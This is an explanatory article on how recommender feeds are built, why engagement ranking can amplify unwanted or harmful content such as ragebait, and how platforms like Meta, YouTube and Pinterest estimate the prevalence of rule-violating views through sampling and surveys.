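# Harmful and unwanted content in recommender systems: how it is measured and what reduces it

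## How a recommendation feed is built and what counts as unwanted or harmful

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts or products, for each user of a service. Recommender systems fill social media feeds, YouTube's queue of next videos and the product rows of online shops. Services use them because their catalogues are too large to browse. Meta (2023), for example, reported that Explore, Instagram's discovery page, draws on billions of items. A system that picks a few dozen items from so many will sometimes pick badly. Most bad picks are just dull, but some upset the viewer and occasionally they lead to an injury. Companies, researchers and legislators have proposed many remedies, and much of their disagreement about what works comes from counting different things as the problem.

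### One request, from catalogue to screen

Suppose a user follows cookery accounts, liked two running videos last week, and now opens Explore. The software can't examine billions of items closely in the time available, so it first narrows them to about a thousand using methods that need little computation, then ranks those using more computationally intensive methods.

The system first narrows the pool of items through candidate generation, which Meta calls retrieval. Several sources run in parallel, including one that collects locally popular posts, one that finds items similar to those the user liked, and one that uses a pair of neural networks. One network turns the user into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each item. Engineers train them together so that a user's numbers lie close to those of items the user is likely to engage with. An item's numbers don't depend on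 the user, so Meta computes them in advance, which makes finding the nearest items quick. Meta also applies some quality judgement at this stage by dropping sexual images and heavily reported posts from a user's history before looking for similar items.

According to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* page, updated in June 2026, Explore first retrieves up to 1,500 items. It then uses two rankers, which are models that score candidate items for a user. The light ranker cuts the 1,500 items to 100, and the heavy ranker orders those 100.

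For each item, the heavy ranker estimates the chance that the user will like it, comment on it, watch more than 95% of it, leave within three seconds, or tap "Not Interested". Measured behaviour towards an item is called engagement. Some of it is explicit feedback, which the user gives on purpose, such as the "Not Interested" tap. The rest is implicit feedback, which the company infers from other behaviour, such as a long view or a quick swipe.

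The system sorts the list by a single score, which is a weighted sum of its predictions. Meta multiplies the predicted chance of each welcome action, such as a click or a like, by a weight specific to that action and adds the results. It then subtracts the weighted predicted chance that the user will ask to see less of such posts. Engineers tune the weights to trade one kind of engagement against another.

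The weights a feed gives to likes, reposts and replies can change which post ranks higher. X, formerly Twitter, published much of its ranking code in 2023, and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives its weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In August 2026 X published new weights, with 5.0 for a reply. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a repost and 0.1% of a reply, and another has chances of 2%, 0.5% and 1%. Multiplying each chance by its weight and adding the results gives the second post the higher score under the 2023 weights, 0.150 to 0.084. If only the reply weight changes, to 5.0, the first post scores higher, 0.075 to 0.065.

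The system then re-ranks the scored list by changing its order or content. Meta may remove or lower items at this stage based on "integrity-related scores", for instance to take out potentially harmful content, and it may keep two posts by the same author from appearing in a row. X similarly filters posts before and after its ranker runs. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced a single post through the company's 2025 code. They found a fixed limit of 48 hours on a post's age and four filters that, when switched on, remove posts that X's language model, Grok, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The code receives only Grok's label, and the release doesn't include the criteria for labelling a post as spam.

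Finally, the app displays the list and logs what the user does with it. The logs become training data, and Meta can retrain its rankers on them every hour, so what a user watches at lunch can affect her feed that evening.

*TGR* (2026), a paper on industrial recommendation, reports that companies have built their systems in stages like these for about a decade. Some now merge the stages. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model that replaced more than 15 candidate generators and all the rankers at the streaming service Yandex Music. In a live test, the number of active users rose by 1.41%. The model does not re-rank items after scoring them, so a video platform that copied the design would have to put its safety checks somewhere else.

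### Recall and nDCG

Engineers judge the two ends of the funnel differently, and recall matters more at the retrieval end. Recall is the share of all the items relevant to a user that a stage lets through. If the catalogue holds 40 videos a user would enjoy and retrieval includes 30 of them among its 1,500 candidates, recall is 30/40, or 0.75. The other 1,470 candidates don't lower recall, and the ranker can still discard them. But no later stage can recover the ten videos that retrieval missed. Meta's *Designing a constrained exploration system* (2020) therefore describes candidate generation as "a recall-heavy stage".

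For the finished list, order matters, because people look at the top and often stop there. The usual measure is nDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain. Give every item a relevance grade, divide the grade by the base-2 logarithm of the item's position plus one, and add up the results. Then divide that sum by the sum for the best possible ordering of the same items. A perfect list scores 1. Here is a list of five items with grades from 0 to 3:

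| Position | Divisor | Grade as shown | Contribution | Grade in best order | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 0 | 0.00 | 2 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 3 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 1 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 2.58 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Sum | | | 3.93 | | 4.76 |

The score is 3.93/4.76, or 0.83. The list loses marks mainly because its best item sits in third place.

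This score does not measure harm. The list would score 0.83 whether the second item was a tedious recipe or footage of a suicide. The grades are also a problem because they often come from logged behaviour. If the user watched the third item to the end and then reported it, a system that grades by watch time would give it a 3. If the system then removed that item, moved the others up and put nothing useful in the empty slot, the score against the same ideal would drop to 0.53, even though the user had asked for the removal by reporting the item.

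People watch videos they object to. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) studied a month of viewing on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, and found that users watched about the same share of a video's length whether or not they flagged it. Users who saw a video twice and flagged it only the second time watched it for an average of 0.5 seconds the first time and 10.7 seconds the second. De Toni and colleagues suspect that people look more closely at a video before reporting it. If so, a long watch time can reflect alarm as well as interest.

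### Irrelevant, disliked, unwanted, harmful, violating

An irrelevant item has nothing to do with the user's interests, like a review of fishing rods shown to someone who has never fished. She only has to swipe past it. A disliked item matches the user's interests but disappoints them. A horror fan who gives a new film two stars out of five still wants horror films, which is why De Toni and colleagues object to the common research shortcut of treating any rating below 3 as a sign of an unwanted or harmful item. They also think skipped songs are a poor proxy for such items.

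An unwanted item is one that the user does not want to be shown, even if it is good or well matched to them. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues, 2025) cites fertility advertisements that YouTube kept showing to infertile women who had tried to opt out. Such advertisements can closely match a woman's search history. The paper also links a large set of film ratings to warnings from Does the Dog Die?, a website where volunteers record whether a film contains an animal's death or any of 136 other things people may wish to avoid. In a random sample of 1,000 users, about 57 to 43 was the split between those who rated films with blood or gore better than films without and those who rated them worse. A single setting for gore would therefore suit only a little over half of them.

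A harmful item is one that is likely to injure the viewer or somebody else, and anyone who uses the term has to state how they define it. For example, a video on counting calories, which the platform permits, helps a man whose doctor has told him to lose weight. The same video may contribute to a relapse in a woman recovering from anorexia, and she may well want it, watch it to the end and search for more. A clip that humiliates a schoolboy who never agreed to be filmed can injure him even if thousands of viewers enjoy it.

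A violating item breaks the platform's written rules, which the calorie video does not do. A fan's upload of a whole pop song can break an intellectual property rule without harming its listeners. A borderline item comes close to breaking a rule but stays within it. An example is a video that praises tiny meals and stops just short of recommending starvation.

User reports are an imprecise measure of which videos break platform rules. Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak, in *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, cite transparency figures showing that only about 37% of user-flagged videos are removed. They interpret this as a sign of inconsistent moderation. That is probably part of the cause, but people also flag videos that upset them without breaking any rule, and the figure doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

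### Who sets the definition

Only users can say which content they find irrelevant, dislike or do not want. Instagram therefore has separate controls for preference ("Not Interested") and suspected rule-breaking ("Report").

Each company decides what violates its own rules, and the rules differ. In *Harmful YouTube Video Detection*, Jo, Wesołowska and Wojcieszak (2024) compare them and find that TikTok's have headings for youth safety and for mental and behavioural health, while Meta's have one for intellectual property. In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) argue that the design team also decides what a good recommendation is, and that users are involved mostly through the clicks the team measures. They want creators, and others whom the system affects, to share in setting its goals. The schoolboy in the clip, for example, is affected by the system but has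 no controls in other people's feeds.

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess the "systemic risks" they create (Article 34) and reduce them (Article 35). Bekavac and Mayer list among these risks the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. The Act names the design of recommender systems as a factor. A feed that pushed a thousand videos like the calorie video at teenagers could be a systemic risk, though the calorie video alone could not.

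The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 sets duties to protect children according to the type of content. Services that children are likely to use must run systems designed to prevent children of any age from encountering pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. For a second group of content, which includes bullying, serious violence and dangerous stunts, services must protect the age groups they judge to be at risk. The Act also covers other content that carries a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. These duties do not protect adults, including those with anorexia.

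Shelby and others reviewed work on sociotechnical harms (harms that arise from a technology together with its social setting) and sorted them into five types. Representational harms demean a group, allocative harms withhold opportunities from it, and quality-of-service harms arise where a system works worse for some people than for others. There are also interpersonal harms, such as harassment, and harms to society at large. Many of these harms arise from how a system behaves across many users. For example, a job site can cause harm by showing engineering vacancies to men more often than to equally qualified women, even if no single vacancy is harmful.

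Jo and colleagues wanted categories that an annotator could recognise from a video alone, so they set aside schemes that rest on the maker's intention or the effect on viewers. Their six for YouTube are:

- information harms, such as conspiracy theories and unverified medical treatments
- hate and harassment
- addictive harms, which cover gambling, drugs, smoking, alcohol and also online gameplay
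- clickbait, including get-rich-quick schemes and gossip
- sexual harms
- physical harms, from self-injury and the promotion of eating disorders to dangerous pranks and graphic violence

A video may belong to several categories at once. The list is broad enough to include footage of online games alongside gambling, which would surprise many parents. A drawback of labeling by content alone is that the calorie video gets the same label for every viewer.

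Even with the categories fixed, whether a video counts as harmful depends on who labels it. *MetaHarm* (Jo and Wojcieszak, 2025) compared three sets of labels for the same 19,422 YouTube videos. Ten trained communication students labelled 78% of them harmful, paid crowdworkers 65%, and OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo 54%. All three agreed on "harmful" for 26% of the videos and on "harmless" for 3%. These percentages don't measure how common harm is on YouTube, because the researchers deliberately searched for harmful videos, using keywords such as "miracle cure" and a list of suspect channels. The crowdworkers barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

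### How the definition limits the remedy

If a video about calories is unwanted because it bores people who never diet, a better ranker will fix the problem, and more engagement data will make the ranker better. That data will not protect a woman with anorexia from the same video, because she engages with it heavily.

When content is a problem because some people don't want it, filtering it for everyone is the wrong approach. The system has to learn each person's preferences from settings or taps and act on them. This could work well for the women who received the fertility advertisements, but it does little for people who want content that is hurting them.

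Removal suits items that break the rules, because one decision holds for every viewer. If the platform extends its rules to cover the calorie video, the man with the doctor's orders loses it too. If it leaves the rules unchanged, the video stays up and is missing from the official prevalence figures, which count only views of violating items. To protect the woman without taking the video away from the man, the company must either know something about the viewer, which raises privacy problems, or limit how many such videos it shows each person, on the theory that one among fifty affects a viewer differently from fifty in a row.

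On the job site, every vacancy is acceptable on its own, so filtering out individual items doesn't help. The problem appears only when someone compares the vacancies shown to men with those shown to women, so it has to be fixed in the ranking.

Where a filter is the right tool, what it removes depends on who labels its training data. In *MetaHarm*, a filter that exactly reproduced the students' judgements would remove 4,620 more of the 19,422 videos than one that exactly reproduced GPT-4-Turbo's.

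## Why ranking by engagement spreads unwanted and harmful items

A ranker that adds up predicted likes, replies and watch time gives the same score to a video that delights people and one that alarms them if it predicts the same behaviour for both. Many harmful items hold people's attention, so they can score highly. *From Detection to Characterization* (2026), a study of Japanese posts on X, reports that ragebait (posts designed to make readers angry so that they respond) tends to spread faster than other posts.

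### What people do and what they want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. Her host concludes that she loves chips and refills the bowl, but she may be hoping he will take it away. If she had finished a bowl of salad, he could more safely assume that she wanted more. A company that ranks by engagement is in the host's position, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue that it can serve users badly even if it cares only about their happiness.

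Their model divides the user into two selves. An impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. A forward-looking self decides whether to open the app at all, and its preferences count as what the user really wants. Four quantities describe a session:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the forward-looking self while that self is still interested.
- *W* is what the same time would be worth away from the app.
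- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the forward-looking self wants another.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

At first the user wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1−*q*) items on average, and each brings a net benefit of *v*−*W*. Then the forward-looking self has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That adds *p*/(1−*p*) items on average, and each costs her *W*. Adding the two phases gives:

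- expected session length = 1/(1−*q*) + *p*/(1−*p*)
- expected net benefit = (*v*−*W*)/(1−*q*) − *pW*/(1−*p*)

If the expected benefit is negative, she stays away. Here is what happens as *p* rises, with *W* at 1, *v* at 1.5 and *q* at 0.9:

| *p* | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

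The company can observe only the middle column. Sessions get longer until the user goes "cold turkey", and they are longest at the point where the app gives her no net benefit. Better content can also lengthen sessions. Raising *q* to about 0.93 and leaving *p* at zero also gives 14 items, but with a net benefit of 7 instead of 1. A company that compared the two changes by session length would rate them equally good.

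Moreish content isn't always bad for the user, since the items that hook people may also be the ones they value. In this example, if *v* rises with *p*, from 1.5 towards 1.9, the benefit climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 at *p* = 0.5, then falls. Sessions are still longest where the benefit reaches zero, at a *p* of about 0.9.

The model assumes that users correctly predict what a visit is worth to them and that their tastes stay fixed, though in other models the feed can change those tastes. It shows that a company can't tell from session length alone whether its users are better off. Finding out how often companies get this wrong on real feeds requires asking users.

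Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed (the chronological feed). Participants rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown more like each one. The differences below are in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings varied in the chronological feed. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

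| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in the tweet, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader's own anger, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the reader's or another political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

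Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the engagement ranking's picks to the chronological feed's, and the ranking also made them a little happier (+0.12). But they wanted its political picks less than the chronological feed's. Engagement seems to be a tolerable proxy for what people want in much of what they read but a poor one in politics, where people respond to things they would rather not see.

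Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers about what they wanted to see, and kept the top ten. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. This is to be expected, because people tend to reject what offends them more than what offends others. The pool may also have held few civil tweets from the other side, since it was small and engagement ranking had picked about half of it.

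*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports a similar result. People were more likely to choose items recommended to fit their actual preferences than items recommended to fit their ideal preferences, and they enjoyed the former more. But they also felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. A company that compared the two kinds of recommendations by clicks alone would have chosen the ones based on actual preferences.

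### How one view becomes thirty recommendations

Each of these mistakes can affect many items, because retrieval fetches items similar to those the user has watched. Suppose a street-fight clip plays to the end while the user answers the door. If one retrieval source takes her ten latest long views and fetches thirty similar items for each, a tenth of its 300 candidates will be items that resemble the fight. For a new user with only two long views, the share would be half. The ranker may still score these candidates low, but its training data include the same log, which records the fight as a completed view.

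A recommender can treat two items as similar even when they are about different things. The numbers that represent each item reflect who engages with it, so two videos end up close together when the same people watch both, and a user who watches a fight may then be shown car crashes. These clips can come from accounts the user doesn't follow. Li and Gao describe how X's 2023 system drew about half of its roughly 1,500 candidates from such accounts, partly by matching users to communities with similar interests. Meta drops heavily reported posts from a user's history, but this helps only when many people object to the same post.

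### A toy feedback loop

If she watches a few of the thirty out of curiosity, the company logs those views too. It then retrains its models on behaviour that its own recommendations helped produce, which creates a feedback loop.

A toy example shows how fast such a loop could run. Harmful items start as 5% of a feed, and each draws 1.5 times the engagement of any other item. In every later round, their share of the feed equals their share of engagement in the round before. The ratio of harmful to other items therefore grows 1.5-fold each round. After ten rounds it has grown about 58-fold, from 5 to 95 to roughly 3 to 1, and harmful items make up about three quarters of the feed.

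| Round | Harmful share of the feed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 4 | 21% |
| 6 | 37% |
| 8 | 57% |
| 10 | 75% |

Real feeds drift far less, mainly because people keep posting new material and users keep seeing accounts they chose to follow. If past engagement determines only half of the toy feed and the other half is new material, 5% of it harmful, the harmful share levels off just under 9%.

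The 1.5-fold advantage is also unlikely to last, because the tenth fight clip in a row is less gripping than the first and some viewers will tap "Not Interested" or close the app. Companies also intervene. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points to a series of temporary emergency changes Facebook made to its news feed after the 2020 US election.

However, a low average can hide a much higher rate for some users. Nine users at 2% and one at 72% also average 9%, which is one reason researchers use simulated accounts to look for drift in individual feeds.

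### Replies on X

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern on X that this kind of loop could explain. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users, who filled in a survey on 19 basic values such as caring and tradition. A language model labelled the values that posts expressed. The researchers then worked out which values made a post from an account the person followed more likely to reach the algorithmic "For You" feed, and compared these with the person's own values.

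People tended to follow accounts whose posts matched their values, with an average score of 0.30 on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The values that X's ranking amplified scored −0.15, so among posts from followed accounts, X tended to promote the ones that matched users' values less. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

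Epstein and colleagues compared only posts from accounts the user follows, which avoids a weakness in the comparison by Milli and colleagues. An engagement-ranked feed may include posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so differences between it and a chronological feed may come from the wider pool of posts as well as from the ranking. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in its own audit of X.

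The researchers think replies explain the mismatch. Users in both parties liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the match was slightly negative (−0.07). Replies were only 6.8% of engagement, but in X's 2023 ranking weights, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. Users who keep arguing with posts they detest may therefore be shown more of them.

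That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers recorded 961 usable acts of engagement from 149 people, of which about 65 would be replies at a rate of 6.8%, and they write that the mechanism still needs a causal test. People may also want posts that don't match their values. Someone who cares little for tradition, for example, may still enjoy pictures of a village wedding. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's own account of the research, overstates the results in reporting that users engage more with content they disagree with, because the findings on likes and reposts suggest the opposite.

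404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, as acknowledging that the component predicting replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait. He said X had since given predicted replies to friends' posts a 15-fold boost, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. That figure is his own, but if it is roughly right, one change to the score removed most of the ragebait.

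Li and Gao treat a reply as a sign of thought, because it takes more effort than a like. Among 2024 election tweets with equal total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement for low-credibility sources and 46% for high-credibility sources. But when they changed the weights in a simulation of X's ranking, the gap in exposure between the two kinds of source barely narrowed and sometimes widened, because enough predicted likes and reposts could still make up for missing replies. A rule that held back a post's score until the ranker predicted enough replies and quotes did narrow the gap. However, some replies may come from quarrels, and a count of replies doesn't distinguish these from thoughtful answers.

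A randomised experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network that lets outsiders build feeds, gives stronger evidence that engagement ranking itself causes harm. William Brady and colleagues recruited 2,000 American users and assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election (Northwestern University, 2026). One feed imitated the engagement ranking of X and Meta, and another was chronological. The engagement feed amplified contentious political content and increased moral outrage. The size of the effect may not carry over to the commercial systems, because the feed only imitated them.

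### What posters learn

Ranking by engagement can also change what people post, because they can see which posts do well. Suppose a local news page publishes a careful report on a planning dispute and an angry one, and the angry one reaches five times as many readers. Its editor then has a reason to write the next story angrily, and so do editors of rival pages who notice. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, argue that ordinary users learn in the same way. Attention-grabbing posts earn likes even when they are inaccurate, so people share more of them, although surveys suggest that people value accuracy.

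Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, calls engagement ranking a "selection environment" for messages and uses the idea to interpret experiments that seem to disagree. Changing people's Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 election altered what they saw but had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months, whereas a later experiment on X did shift some opinions. Neither result rules out an effect on what people post, because whether or not researchers change a participant's feed, it still contains posts written by people who have spent years learning what the ranking rewards.

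For the same reason, Milli and colleagues may have underestimated the effect of Twitter's ranking. Their chronological feed contained tweets by people who had already adapted to that ranking. In the toy feed, if posters respond until 10% of new material is harmful instead of 5%, the harmful share levels off at about 16% instead of 9%, even though the ranker hasn't changed. Clementson's article is a commentary and doesn't measure the effect. Measuring it would require changing the ranking for a whole community of posters and readers and waiting for the posters to adjust.

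### How much users choose for themselves

Some researchers think this account blames ranking too much. Milli and colleagues note that later work on YouTube's supposed "rabbit holes" found that viewers often reached extreme videos through subscriptions and links from other sites. Media Bias Detector's *Examining media coverage of misinformation* cites research by Hosseinmardi and Watts that found people watch extreme content mainly because they seek it out, and a more recent finding that only 0.4% of recommendations led to videos from extremist channels.

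Large totals can also mislead. In 2017, Facebook reported that posts by a Russian troll operation had reached as many as 126 million Americans. According to *What public discourse gets wrong about misinformation online*, from the University of Pennsylvania, those posts made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

These are good reasons to doubt that recommendations turn large numbers of ordinary viewers into extremists, but they are weaker as a general defence of engagement ranking. If 0.4% of recommendations are extremist videos, someone who gets 250 recommendations a week would be offered about one such video a week. The ranking also partly shapes people's choices, because they follow accounts that the feed has shown them.

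Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues tested this in the X experiment that Clementson mentions. Nature Asia reports that they randomly assigned 4,965 users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. The algorithmic feed led people to follow more conservative political accounts and made some of their opinions more conservative. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following the accounts they had found through it.

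The argument from choice is strongest when people have thought about what they want. If a man deliberately subscribes to a channel that promotes starvation diets, and would say in a survey that he wants more of it, his impulses and his considered preferences agree. A ranker that followed his considered preferences would still recommend the channel.

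## How platforms measure exposure: view sampling and user surveys

Platforms log every view, but nobody has checked most posts for rule violations. Platforms therefore use a sample to estimate what share of all views went to posts that break their rules. Meta calls this share prevalence, and YouTube calls it the violative view rate.

Facebook (2019) likened prevalence to an air-quality reading that gives the percentage of nitrogen dioxide in the air. Removal counts are much harder to interpret. In the first quarter of 2025, Facebook removed 6.8 million items under its policy on suicide, self-injury and eating disorders. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) points out that nobody can tell from that number how common such content is. If removals double, the company may have become better at finding these posts, or people may have posted twice as many.

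The share of removals that software finds before any user complains is also a poor measure of exposure. For hate speech on Facebook, it rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but Facebook (2021) warned that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". If software caught one violating post in a hundred and nobody reported the other 99, the rate would be 100%.

Companies count views because a post that nobody sees does little harm. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* compares a video that stays up for more than a day and gets 100 views with one that gets thousands in a few hours. The first looks worse by removal speed, but the second reaches far more people.

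### From a sample of views to a percentage

The simplest method is to draw 4,000 of a day's views at random and have trained reviewers check the videos. If 8 of those views are of violating videos, the estimated rate is 8/4,000, or 0.2% of views. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to the next, is √(0.002 × 0.998 / 4,000), or about 0.07 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.06% to 0.34%. This is too wide to be of much use, because the true rate could halve without anyone noticing.

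YouTube gets a narrower interval by looking harder where violations are likely. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, describes how software first gives each video a risk score. YouTube divides views into four bands by score, plus a fifth for videos that have no score yet, often because somebody has only just uploaded them. It then samples the riskier bands more heavily. Barnett, a statistician at MIT, illustrates the method with an invented population of views:

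| Risk band | Share of all views | Views sampled | Share that violate | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 80% | 2,098 | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Second lowest | 10% | 828 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Second highest | 5% | 584 | 1% | 0.05% |
| Highest | 1% | 256 | 5% | 0.05% |
| No score | 4% | 234 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| All views | 100% | 4,000 | | 0.20% |

Reviewers would find about 24 violating views in this sample instead of 8. Dividing 24 by 4,000 would give 0.6%, which is three times too high, because the sample overrepresents risky videos. YouTube corrects for this by multiplying each band's rate by that band's share of all views and adding the results. The standard error falls from 0.07 to 0.054 percentage points without extra reviewing.

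A single day's estimate is still rough, so YouTube publishes a quarterly average of the daily estimates, giving more weight to days with more views. Averaging 91 days like the one in the table would shrink the 95% margin to about 0.01 percentage points. YouTube published that same margin for the first quarter of 2021, when its rate was 0.18%.

Barnett endorses the method, but Google paid for his assessment, and he did not have access to the underlying data or evaluate the reviewers' decisions. His conclusion gives the rate as about 0.01%, while his own table has 0.18%. He seems to have copied the margin of error by mistake.

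Pinterest, the image-sharing site, uses a similar method without the bands. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a daily sample in which a post's chance of selection rises with both its views and its risk score. If *C* is a post's number of views, *p* is its chance of being drawn, and *Y* is 1 for a violating post and 0 for any other, then

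prevalence = sum of (*C* × *Y* / *p*) ÷ sum of (*C* / *p*)

with both sums taken over the sampled posts. Dividing by *p* undoes the favouritism. If two posts have the same number of views and one is ten times as likely to be drawn, it counts a tenth as much when it is. A poor risk score therefore makes the estimate noisier without biasing it. Compared with sampling by views alone, the scores raised the share of violating posts in Pinterest's samples 6- to 11-fold.

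A language model now labels most of the sample, and specialists check its decisions against their own. Dobi and colleagues report that its accuracy was within about 3% of human reviewers' accuracy, at roughly a twentieth of the cost per label. Pinterest can therefore measure prevalence every day instead of monthly or quarterly. In one policy area, 50,000 labels a day give it an 80% chance of detecting a 6% relative change from one week to the next. The company keeps the actual rates confidential.

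### The latest figures and what moves them

Meta does publish its rates, as ranges. These are the main changes in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026):

| Type of content | Q4 2025 | Q2 2026 | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent and graphic, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% | Real-world events |
| Violent and graphic, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |
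| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% | Language models closed gaps in enforcement |

The share of YouTube views that were of violating videos fell from 0.63–0.72% in late 2017 to 0.16–0.18% in late 2020. The company said at the time that it would not disclose the total number of violating views, according to the NZ Herald. Even a low rate can mean a large total. Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed, now averages over 200 billion views a day, and if 0.17% of those were of violating videos, the total would be more than 340 million a day.

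These rates can change because a company changed its rules, even if people are seeing the same content. When YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, its rate rose slightly, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Some previously allowed videos now counted as violating. If a company instead permits an insult it used to ban, posts containing that insult no longer count toward prevalence, even if people see them more often.

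Meta relaxed some of its rules in early 2025, including those on hate speech. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that in the first figures after the change, violent content and bullying rose on Facebook while removals fell. Looser rules alone would not raise prevalence, so weaker enforcement may explain the rise.

Measured rates can also change because reviewers start applying the same rule differently. Instagram's rate for nudity and sexual activity rose by about half in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says only that the rate "appeared to increase", and attributes this to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the same reason for several increases, and *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gives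 it for a rise in violent content on Facebook.

It takes very little to produce such a jump when violations are rare. Suppose 145 of every 100,000 views are of violating posts, and reviewers catch them all but also wrongly flag one in a thousand of the acceptable ones. That adds about 100 false alarms, and the measured rate comes out at 0.245% instead of 0.145%. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

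true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Here *r* is the share of violating views that reviewers catch and *f* is the share of acceptable views that they wrongly flag. With a measured rate of 0.245%, *r* of 1 and *f* of 0.1%, the corrected rate is 0.145%. It is difficult to know *f* precisely enough, since an error of 0.05 percentage points would change the answer by a third. Pinterest leaves the correction out of its main figure and tracks *r* and *f* separately. Its intervals, like YouTube's, cover sampling error but not labelling mistakes, although Dobi and colleagues find that labelling decisions and shifts in topic often cause more day-to-day variation than sampling does.

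This makes Meta's latest increase harder to interpret. In March 2026 the company announced that it would start using AI tools to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. Wars or disasters could well have increased the amount of graphic footage on Instagram, but Meta's way of measuring it seems to have changed over the same period. Relabelling a few thousand older samples with the new tools would show how much of the rise came from the tools.

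### What 0.145% means for one user

Suppose someone sees 300 Instagram posts a day, or 2,100 a week. At 0.145%, the middle of Meta's latest range for violent and graphic content, about three of those posts would be violating (2,100 × 0.00145 = 3.05). If every view carries the same risk, about 95% of such users would see at least one violating post in a week, since the chance of seeing none is (1 − 0.00145)^2,100, or about 5%.

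Prevalence doesn't measure how views are spread across users, so a rate that seems negligible may mean that nearly everybody sees violent content every week or that most people never see any. One way to find out is to ask people what they have seen.

### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

In the summer of 2021, Instagram surveyed a random sample of its users about 22 kinds of bad experience, in what it called the BEEF (Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework) survey. In slides that became public as a court exhibit, Instagram (2024) explains that an existing survey mainly covered violations of its rules, but people also have bad experiences for other reasons. The new questions covered bullying, unwanted nudity and self-harm, as well as feeling worse about oneself because of other people's posts, seeing too many advertisements, and the app crashing.

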